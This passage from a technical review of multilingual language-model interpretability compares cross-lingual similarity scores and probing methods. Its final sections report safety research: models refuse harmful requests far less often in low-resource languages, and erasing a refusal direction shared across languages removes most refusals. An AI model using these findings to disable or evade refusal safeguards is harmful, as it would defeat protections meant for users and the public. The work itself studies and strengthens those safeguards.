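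ILO doesn't check whether the neighbours are translations. A French comma surrounded by English, Spanish and German commas counts as much as a French word surrounded by its translations. If a model's vectors carried no information, each token's neighbours would be random and ILO would be about 0.97 for ten languages. Shuffling the sentence pairs can't provide a null baseline, because ILO never uses the pairs. A high value is a good sign only if other evidence shows that the model still represents different meanings differently.

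*GMM dominance* (GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model) comes from a 2025 proposal by Shani and Basirat. It begins by keeping only the principal components that account for 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two. It then describes each language's tokens by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with that language's mean and covariance, and works out which language's cloud fits each token best. The score is the fraction of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own:

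$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{\,i : \max_{\ell \neq \ell(i)} P(\ell \mid h_i) > P(\ell(i) \mid h_i)\Big\},$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the actual language of token $i$ and $P(\ell \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the fitted clouds give to language $\ell$. In other words, $\lambda$ is the error rate of a classifier that guesses the language of each token. With ten equally common languages, random guessing would give 0.9.

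### A model that dominance gets wrong

| Model | Dominance | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

XGLM-4.5B transfers between languages much better than OPT-6.7B and almost as well as BLOOM-7.1B. Its ILO score is also closest to BLOOM-7.1B's, but by dominance it shares as little across languages as OPT-6.7B.

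To find out why the scores disagree, Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language from three versions of the vectors: the full vector, the principal components that dominance keeps, and the directions it discards. In BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, at the layers where dominance was high, probes on the kept components did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded directions were 96 to 99% accurate.

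In these layers, two components account for 98% of the variance, so dominance is computed only in the plane they span, which doesn't capture language identity. The languages' representations overlap in that plane, and the classifier can do little but guess. Qwen3-8B's dominance of 0.90 is exactly the error rate of guessing. In XGLM-4.5B, the 98% cut keeps about 1,700 components that still contain language identity, so the classifier rarely makes a mistake. The gap between XGLM-4.5B's 0.03 and Qwen3-8B's 0.90 reflects what the cut removed more than how much each model shares across languages.

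The probes on the full vectors were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model, including SmolLM3, which has the highest ILO. A token's neighbours can therefore come from several languages even when a probe can easily identify the token's own language.

The same models still collapse to two components when 90% of the variance is kept instead of 98%. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026), which replicates the method, sets a higher minimum number of components by hand. The minimum is 4 for BLOOM and 5 for mGPT, another multilingual model, when comparing separate languages, and as many as 200 when comparing dialects. This avoids the collapse, but the score then depends partly on the minimum chosen.

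Instruction tuning raised dominance in BLOOM-560M much more than it raised ILO. The number of components at the peak layer fell from 20 to 2 at the same time, so much of the rise in dominance may come from having fewer components rather than from greater sharing.

### How well the four scores predict transfer

Holmström and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each similarity score and transfer, then added three controls. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models are in the same order on both measures.

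| Score | Rank correlation | Controlling for size | Tasks passed | Within-family p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Larger models tend to be better at everything, so a score that rises with model size would correlate with transfer even if sharing representations across languages had no effect. A partial correlation removes the part of both the score and transfer that the number of parameters can predict. With this control, the correlations with transfer changed little for ILO, ANC and dominance.

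Four scores and five tasks make 20 tests. If none of the scores were related to transfer, about one test in 20 would still be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for multiple testing by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one, in position $k$, that is no larger than $0.05k/20$. Only the tests up to that position count as significant. ILO and ANC were significant on every task, dominance was significant on Belebele and XQuAD, and CKA was significant on none.

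*Shuffling within families.* Models in the same family have similar training data, tokenizers and architectures, any of which could affect both the similarity score and transfer. Suppose three models in one family have similarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and transfer scores of 0.43, 0.42 and 0.41, while three in another have similarity scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and transfer scores of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61. Within each family, models with higher similarity scores transfer worse. But the rank correlation over all six models is 0.54 because of between-family confounding: the second family is higher on both measures.

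To test whether differences between model families explain the whole correlation, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times, swapping scores only between models in the same family. This keeps the differences between families in place, so if they were the whole explanation, the shuffled scores should often correlate as strongly as the real ones. They did in 40% of the shuffles for ANC, but in only 1.4% for ILO.

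ILO is therefore the only score that passes all three controls. Holmström and colleagues recommend using it as the main measure of sharing and reporting the anisotropy diagnostics alongside it.

### How far the evidence supports ILO

The control for size and the control for family are separate, and no test in the study applies both at once. This matters because size is an excellent predictor of transfer within a family. These are the rank correlations with transfer inside each family of five models:

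| Family | Number of parameters | ILO | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| XGLM | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.70 |

In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO ranks the models in exactly the same order as size does, so its success within those families can't be separated from the effect of size. In XGLM the two rankings differ, and transfer follows size. The within-family result is therefore weak evidence that ILO adds anything to knowing a model's size. The contrast with ANC also looks less impressive, since ANC fails the test mainly because of XGLM.

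The exception in XGLM is its largest model, XGLM-7.5B, which has the family's lowest ILO (0.24) but its best transfer (0.60). A possible explanation, which favours ILO, is that fine-tuning raised the model's score. Holmström and colleagues report that scores usually changed very little after fine-tuning, but XGLM-7.5B's ILO rose by 0.18 to 0.29 on every task. The correlation therefore paired the fine-tuned model's transfer with the base model's much lower ILO.

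Comparisons between families have a different weakness. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that 21 models from five families are closer to five independent cases than to 21. When averaged by family, ILO and transfer rank the families in the same order (OPT, BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3). Two unrelated rankings of five families would match exactly only once in 120 times, so this is probably not luck. But it could easily reflect a common cause. OPT and BLOOM were trained on 180 and 350 billion tokens, while SmolLM3 and Qwen3 were trained on 11 and 36 trillion. More training could improve both ILO and transfer without one leading to the other.

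Comparing languages within a single model avoids differences in model family and size. For each model, Holmström and colleagues correlated each non-English language's score with transfer to that language. The typical correlation was 0.68 for ILO and 0.77 for ANC computed between that language and English, so ANC does at least as well here. With a control for differences between models, the correlations were 0.73 for ILO and 0.69 for ANC. Neither analysis controls for the amount of training text in each language, which could again drive both the score and transfer.

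ILO also resembles transfer in form, because it measures how closely the languages' vectors mix, and a classifier trained on English vectors will tend to give the right answer for French vectors that lie nearby. Holmström and colleagues raise this objection and reply that dominance resembles transfer in the same way but predicts it less well. Their reply is not strong, because their own probes show that dominance fails for a separate reason.

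For each model and task, Holmström and colleagues also chose the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best results in the non-English languages, so the transfer scores are somewhat better than a developer with only English data could expect. All ten languages have plenty of text online, and the researchers say they can't tell whether ILO would remain the best score for languages with little training data, where a reliable score would be most useful.

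In an intervention experiment, Wilie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in one language at a time, and ILO fell from about the fourth layer onwards. When they froze the first 12 layers during fine-tuning, ILO stayed near its original level and transfer improved for all ten training languages. After training on English, for example, average accuracy in the other languages was 26.7% with freezing and 20.4% without.

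One would expect this result if the overlap helps transfer. But freezing protects everything those layers do, not just the overlap between languages, and accuracy also rose in English, from 43.2% to 46.8%. Wilie and colleagues are also more cautious about their score than Holmström and colleagues. They write that it does not predict transfer, because it measures general mixing rather than the information a particular task needs.

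### Why CKA did so badly

The common offset that Holmström and colleagues blame can't explain CKA's poor result, because CKA subtracts it. Dominant directions of variance are a better candidate explanation.

ANC predicts transfer far better than CKA. Both use averaged sentence vectors and remove the mean, but CKA gives more weight to the directions with the most variance. That weighting may explain the gap, but the comparison isn't conclusive because CKA also ignores rotations and ANC does not. If the sentence averages in Qwen3-8B are as concentrated as its token vectors, its CKA score of 0.63 reflects little more than two directions, while XGLM-4.5B's score of 0.66 reflects many, so the two scores would describe different things.

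The bias from small samples may also contribute. It would raise the score of OPT-6.7B because that model's variance is spread over many directions, yet the model transfers poorly and should score near the bottom. CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models. Recomputing it with the debiased formula, and again without the two largest directions, would show how much each explanation accounts for.

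### MEXA: comparing each language with English

A developer may want to know how well one model will work in each of 200 languages, including many for which no test exists. For this purpose, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, proposed a score that needs only about 100 parallel sentences. A sentence counts as aligned if its cosine similarity with its English translation is higher than its similarity with any other English sentence, and also higher than the similarity of that translation with any other sentence in the language:

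$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\,i : c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\Big\},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the similarity of sentence $i$ in the language to English sentence $j$. This is nearest-neighbour retrieval that has to succeed in both directions. The score expected by chance is $1/(2n-1)$, or about 0.005 for 100 sentences.

Kargaran and colleagues tested their alignment score, MEXA, on nine models trained mainly on English. They computed the scores from FLORES sentences and Bible verses, then compared them with the models' results on Belebele and on translated versions of two English exams. The correlation between scores and results across languages averaged 0.90. Unlike Holmström and colleagues, they did not fine-tune the models but gave them five examples in the prompt.

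MEXA is impressive as a way of estimating where a model will do badly, but it is weaker evidence that alignment with English is why a model does well. Languages with a lot of training text probably have both better representations and better test results, so MEXA could predict those results well even if alignment had no effect on them. The FLORES sentences also come from the same source as Belebele's passages, although the Bible verses don't have that problem.

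MEXA is also of little use for a model that shares representations among languages other than English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a small GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The model's features responded most evenly to the different languages in layers 5 and 6, the same pattern as in a model trained mostly on English. Comparing its representations of French and English sentences could miss this sharing completely. One would have to use one of its training languages as the reference.

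### DALI: comparing right and wrong answers

The amount of training text may explain why some languages have both higher alignment and higher accuracy, so a natural next step is to compare questions within one language. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's representation of a French question is closer to the English version when the model answers correctly. Their Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) scores each question 1 or 0.

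Take a story that begins "Paul watered his plant every day" and has two possible endings. With each ending attached, in each language, there are four texts:

- E1: Paul watered his plant every day. It grew.
- E2: Paul watered his plant every day. It died.
- F1: Paul arrosait sa plante tous les jours. Elle a grandi.
- F2: Paul arrosait sa plante tous les jours. Elle est morte.

DALI is 1 if both pairs of translations have a higher cosine similarity than both mismatched pairs. Suppose E1 and F1 have a similarity of 0.92 and E2 and F2 have 0.90, while E1 and F2 have 0.88 and E2 and F1 have 0.87. DALI is then 1, because each ending, in either language, is more similar to its own translation than to the translation of the other ending.

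This test is easy to pass because there are only two endings. If the four similarities came in random order, the two translation pairs would rank highest one time in six. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter version, in which the translations must also be more similar to each other than the two texts in the same language are. If E1 and E2 have a similarity of 0.95, the example fails. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of Hindi stories passed the original test but only 64.9% passed the strict one.

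They used both versions, together with MEXA computed on the questions themselves, to study Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in English, and compared those it also got right in the other language with those it got wrong. Alignment was higher for the questions it got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The 33 comparisons are not independent, because they apply three measures to the same 11 combinations of language and benchmark.

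An earlier version of the work, by Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat (2025), reported weaker evidence. On Belebele, DALI had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy across 81 languages. Within a language, however, alignment usually did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, except on Belebele. That version included questions the model got wrong in English. Many of those are too hard for the model, so better alignment with English would not help. This may be why the later version, which excluded them, found a clearer difference. Either way, the link between alignment and accuracy is much weaker for single questions than for whole languages.

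A weak link between similarity and transfer could be causal, or it could arise because bad translation makes a question both less similar to the English one and harder to answer. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore tried to correct wrong answers by activation patching. They took a question that the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, and copied the model's vector at one token from the English run into the Italian run. As a control, they copied a vector from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter.

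At layer 14, copying the second-to-last token's vector from the English run into the Italian run corrected 68.9% of 148 wrong answers on the Italian version of Belebele. For 41.2% of the 148, only the vector from the matching question worked. The other corrections may have come from copying little more than the answer letter. In the last layer, copying the final token's vector corrected nearly every answer, but this is trivial because it replaces the Italian run's output with the English one.

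Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the errors. The experiment shows that the model can use content from the English run in the Italian one. But a vector from a question the model has answered correctly may already contain the result of its reasoning, such as which option fits the passage. Copying it could then fix an Italian run in which the model had represented the question correctly and made its mistake afterwards. A direct test would be to compare the patch's success on questions where DALI is 0 and questions where it is 1. If misalignment is the cause, the patch should help more where DALI is 0.

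## Training probes in one language and testing them in another

Training a probe in one language and testing it in another tests whether a single property, such as whether a noun is plural or a claim is true, can be read out in the same way in both languages. A similarity score instead depends on everything in a vector at once.

The researcher labels sentences for the property in both languages and records the model's vectors at one layer. A linear probe then predicts the label from the sign of

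$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is a sentence's vector, $w$ is a direction and $b$ sets the threshold. Logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit the English labels. A simpler method, called difference in means, sets $w$ to the average vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Either way, the researcher applies the English probe to the French vectors without refitting it.

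Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and adding a constant to every French score doesn't change it.

### Reading the table of languages

Repeating this for every pair of languages gives a table of scores by training and test language. Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model*, made such a table for mBERT, using questions whose answers appear in a passage. They fine-tuned the whole model instead of training a probe on fixed vectors, so the fine-tuning may have created some of the alignment, but the table is read the same way. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the correct answer.

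| Training language | English test | Chinese test | Korean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6 | 78.8 | 69.3 |
| Chinese | 53.8 | 88.7 | 78.2 |
| Korean | 68.4 | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Each column uses a single test set, so the fair comparisons are within a column. Probes trained on English score 10 points lower on the Chinese test than probes trained on Chinese, while probes trained on Chinese score 35 points lower on the English test than probes trained on English. The English training set was larger, which could explain this difference without English having a special place in the model. Hsu and colleagues found that the choice and size of the training set mattered much more than whether they had translated it into the test language.

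For a probe, the most common patterns are these:

| Within English | Within French | English probe on French | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Common read-out, unless a shortcut explains it |
| Works | Works | Works only after centring | Same direction, with an offset |
| Works | Works | Fails even after centring | Different directions, or an English probe that relied on something specific to English |
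| Works | Works | Reliably wrong | Direction reversed |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Property not linearly readable in French, or bad French data |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No evidence about sharing |

When a probe fails in every language, the layer may be wrong, there may be too few examples, or only a non-linear probe may be able to read the property. The tokenizer can also be at fault. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, found that one tokenizer silently discarded non-Latin script, which turned every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt into the same empty prompt. They now check that each prompt survives being tokenized and converted back to text.

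A probe that is consistently wrong is more informative than one that guesses, because its direction still separates true statements from false ones, with the sign reversed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated versions of the statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

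Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes transfer poorly between tasks. If a probe trained on English fails on French questions from a new dataset, researchers should also test it on English questions from that dataset. A drop in both languages would suggest that the change of dataset contributed to the failure.

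Even on matched data, a probe can fail to transfer when the two languages share a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about different kinds of truth. In the first section's toy model, a probe that uses only x₂ classifies every English sentence correctly but outputs zero for every French one, although x₁ separates the animals in both languages. Training on several languages and testing on a held-out one makes it harder for the probe to rely on a direction that only one language uses.

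### A shared direction that the English probe misses

Suppose that, along some direction, positive English sentences lie at +1 and negative ones at −1, while positive French sentences lie at +3 and negative ones at +1. A probe trained on English with its threshold at 0 labels every French sentence positive, so its accuracy on a balanced French test set is 50%.

The two French groups are as far apart as the English ones, and in the same order. Subtracting the French mean, 2, moves them to +1 and −1 and makes the English probe 100% accurate on them. The AUROC was already 1 before the subtraction, because every French positive scored higher than every French negative.

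The low accuracy was a false negative, because centring shows that the property lies along the same direction in both languages. This is evidence that the same read-out would work in both if it accounted for the language of the text. The centred result may still be misleading about the model itself, because a later layer with a fixed threshold at 0 would make the same errors as the uncentred probe unless it corrected for language. Neither result shows whether any later layer uses this direction.

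Centring also depends on the mix of labels. If 90% of the French sentences were positive, their mean would be 2.8 and the positives would be only 0.2 above the threshold, so a little noise could push many of them below it. This is another reason to take the means from parallel text.

Offsets like this occur in real models. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, plotted LLaMA3-8B's vectors for parallel questions in five languages. The languages formed separate clusters in the early and late layers and came closer together in the middle layers, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. An English probe could therefore need a large correction at one layer and hardly any at another.

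### Scores that are too high

Some probes can succeed by memorising. A part-of-speech probe, for example, might learn from its training sentences that "cat" is a noun and "sleeps" is a verb, even if the model's vectors reflect only which word is present. For *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a control in which every word type gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define

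$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a large neural probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. A linear probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the model, even though it is slightly lower.

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measure how much effort the probe needs. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the vectors, and count the bits. The labels go out in blocks ending at items $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes, and a probe trained on everything sent so far predicts each later block:

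$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the vectors and labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items. A short code means the probe learns the property from few examples.

Without a probe, encoding the labels of 1,000 French sentences takes 1,000 bits if there are two possible labels. If a probe guesses for the first 100 sentences and then gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the total is about 237 bits. If it needs 500 sentences to reach the same level, the total is 576 bits, although the final accuracy is identical. The number of bits saved by training on English could therefore measure transfer. A probe trained on English that gave the right label a probability of 0.9 from the first French sentence would need only 152 bits, 85 fewer than the probe that guessed for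 the first 100.

To keep a probe from succeeding by memorising words, researchers can put all forms of a word, such as "cat" and "cats", on the same side of the split between training and test data. When the probe is tested in another language, translations such as French "chat" have to go on that side too, because the vector for "chat" may be close enough to that of "cat" for the probe to reuse a memorised answer.

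A sentence and its translations also need to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. A linear probe with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If the French test sentences are translations of the English training sentences, the probe can label them correctly without having learned the property, because each French vector lies near its English counterpart. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by keeping each claim on the same side of the split in all eight languages. A researcher can measure the problem by training the probe on randomly labeled English sentences and testing it on translations that keep those labels, since any accuracy above chance then comes from matching sentences to their translations.

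*Surface cues.* A probe may also pick up length or shared names, so its score needs comparing with what the text alone gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, the best prediction from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

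With a ceiling of 0.7, a probe score of 0.6 covers 83% of the range between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1, but only 50% if the floor is 0.5.

A probe may also do worse in French because the translation lost information, which lowers the ceiling, even if the model represents what remains just as well. Garg saw a similar effect in a synthetic statistics task after changing the data to contain less information about the answer. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered nearly the same share of the range between floor and ceiling. The floor for a transferred probe should also come from transfer, for example from a classifier trained to predict labels from sentence length in English and tested in French.

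Hsu and colleagues tested whether mBERT relied on cues that don't depend on vocabulary by replacing every Chinese word with another Chinese word. The English-trained model's score fell from 78.8 to 17.5. It should still have performed well if it had found answers by a strategy that works in any language, such as matching words between question and passage. The drop is good evidence against pure word matching, although replacing the words could also disrupt processing that word matching depends on.

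### What researchers found in mBERT

In an early study of mBERT, *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Pires, Schlinger and Garrette fine-tuned the model to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in another. After training on Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, it was 91% accurate on Hindi, which is written in Devanagari. The two languages are closely related but share almost no written words, so word overlap cannot explain the result. When the model was trained on English and tested on Japanese, it was only about 49% accurate.

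They also looked at the vectors without fine-tuning the model. They averaged the difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations, added this average to each English vector, and searched for the nearest German sentence. The nearest sentence was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers, so a constant offset accounted for much of the distance between the two languages.

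Libovický, Rosa and Fraser studied the offset in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They found that mBERT-style vectors were only moderately language-neutral, but became more so after subtracting each language's mean, which requires no translations. Their other remedy was to fit a projection on a small set of parallel sentences. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove all language identity, since languages can also differ in how their vectors spread. The 21-model study in the previous section found that a linear probe could identify the language at every layer, even where the languages' tokens mixed closely.

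For *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), Chi, Hewitt and Manning used a probe that predicts a sentence's grammatical tree instead of a label. It learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

approximates the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. In 11 languages, they found that a matrix learned from some languages also recovered much of the tree structure in others, which suggests that the languages encode syntax in overlapping subspaces. An offset between languages can't hide this overlap, because both words come from the same sentence and the subtraction cancels anything they have in common.

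In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used a probe to find the neurons (single coordinates of the representation) that were most informative about each of 14 grammatical categories, such as number and gender, in 43 languages. They then counted how many of these neurons the languages shared. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 768 would share 3.3 on average. The overlap was significantly greater than chance, but it varied with the category, how closely related the languages were, and the amount of training text in each language.

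### Grammar in current decoders

Two studies from 2026 trained probes on English to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. It first shows that probes work when trained and tested within German, French, Russian, Hebrew or Mandarin. It then tests the English probes on these languages and concludes that the models have language-general encodings of grammaticality. Because probes work within each language, a failed transfer could not simply mean that the model lacks a grammaticality signal in the test language.

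*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on English and tested them on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. These probes generally predicted grammaticality better than the model's sentence probabilities did, which also depend on how plausible a sentence's meaning is. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. The paper suggests that this is because English dominates the models' training data, but as with mBERT, differences between the probes' training sets could produce a similar asymmetry.

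### Harmful requests: easy and hard negatives

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training text. Safety researchers can train probes in one language and test them in another to help developers learn whether the models fail to detect the harm or detect it and answer anyway.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied transfer between languages in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Aziz et al. computed a difference-in-means direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the low-resource ones. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the low-resource languages, even where the models rarely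 refused.

The scores were offset as in the worked example, but in the opposite direction. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones, so a threshold set on the high-resource languages could miss them. One or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. With so few examples, adjusting the existing direction usually worked better than estimating a new one. Description length measures this kind of saving.

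They also trained classifiers on the high-resource languages plus one low-resource language and tested them on that language and the other low-resource ones. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that were flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Model | F1, same language | F1, other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.792 |
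| Llama | 0.804 | 0.628 |

The Llama result is worse than it looks, because the test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and a classifier that labeled every prompt harmful would get an F1 score of about 0.70.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such tests are too easy, because the harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in style and topic. In an easy set of this kind, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. They built a harder set from XSTest, in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as "How do I kill a Python process?" resembles a question about killing a person. Length gave only 0.53 there. (Their paper once calls the 200 "harmful" prompts safe, but XSTest does contain 200 unsafe prompts alongside 250 safe ones.) They trained a separate English probe for each set and tested both on translations. The AUROCs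 for Qwen2.5-7B include:

| Language | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed almost the same pattern. Constant offsets do not affect AUROC, so resetting the threshold could not improve the Amharic result. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages.

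The experiment shows convincingly that success on the easy set doesn't guarantee success on the hard one. The conclusion about representations is less secure because the experiment included no probe trained on Amharic, and the model might represent harmfulness along a different direction in that language. Training also used all 450 English prompts, and testing used translations of the same prompts. The high French scores could therefore come partly from matching translations to their English originals, and the low Amharic score from a failure to match them.

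Translation quality is another possible cause. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overlap, but the AUROC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This is evidence against translation quality as the cause, but it does not rule it out, because a hard pair may depend on one word, and mistranslating that word would hardly change the average overlap. Higher tokenizer fertility was also associated with larger drops, but nine languages are too few to separate its effect from that of the amount of training text.

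Probes also misclassify hard negatives when no translation is involved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes tested on an independent set of prompts flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Some of what transfers between languages may therefore be a representation of alarming vocabulary.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

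A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, such as x₁ in the split version of the toy model. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. They asked eight models whether 1,500 claims were true, in eight languages. On Arabic claims, the answers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing. A probe trained on its activations for Arabic claims reached 0.871. (Two thirds of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so names that recur in the training and test claims may have helped the probe.)

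To test use, researchers change the vector along the probe's direction during the model's run. With $w$ scaled to length one, erasing and steering are

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h + \alpha w .$$

Erasing removes the vector's component along $w$, and steering adds a chosen multiple of $w$ to the vector. If erasing or steering along a direction found in English changes the corresponding behaviour in French, the model's French computation depends on that direction. Neither intervention needs a donor prompt, unlike activation patching.

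In the toy model, the English probe adds x₁ and x₂, so $w = (1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt2$. Erasing this direction from "Le chat dort" changes the vector from (1, 0, 1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1). The lead of "chat" over "chien" falls from 2 to 1 in the common version but stays at 2 in the split version. The answer is still "chat" in both, so counting changed answers would miss this difference.

Steering with $\alpha = -2$ changes the common version's answer to "chien", as it should, but changes the split version's answer to the English word "dog", because the intervention made x₂ strongly negative. Researchers therefore need to check that the output changes in the expected way and to the right language, and that a random direction of the same size doesn't have the same effect. A lack of effect is also weak evidence, since a real model may encode the same property along several directions.

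In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied both interventions to refusal in 14 languages. The directions computed from English, German, Chinese and Thai prompts were nearly parallel, and erasing any one of them removed most refusals in the other languages where the model normally refused. This is good evidence that the model uses the same direction across languages, and much stronger evidence than parallel directions alone. But of the harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues kept only those the model was inclined to refuse, so the direction may represent the coming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request.

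The result is less clear for languages in which models rarely refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from about 90% to just over 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal even in their own language, so their failure in English isn't evidence that the model represents refusal separately in those languages.

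Ivanova also found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from the English one, although the English direction still had a large effect in both languages. A model can therefore use the same direction to some extent in two languages even when the directions estimated for each have a low cosine similarity, perhaps because the estimates are noisy.

Aziz and colleagues found that steering could restore refusals in many low-resource languages, but it had to be stronger than in high-resource ones, as one would expect if the scores start lower. Even then, some prompts were still not refused. The researchers also used their classifier to decide when to steer, adding the direction for prompts classified as harmful and erasing it for the rest. In the low-resource languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

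For truth, Ahmad and colleagues moved the whole vector at up to three layers by subtracting the language's mean, applying a rotation fitted on parallel claims, and adding the English mean. This raised the small Llama's AUROC on Arabic claims from 0.523 to 0.841, so its later layers could use the information once it was in the English position. Across models and languages, the rotation alone gave 74% of the improvement and the shift alone 43% (the two overlap), so centring alone would not have been enough. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotation on mismatched claims, the average AUROC fell from 0.820 in the unmodified models to 0.621.

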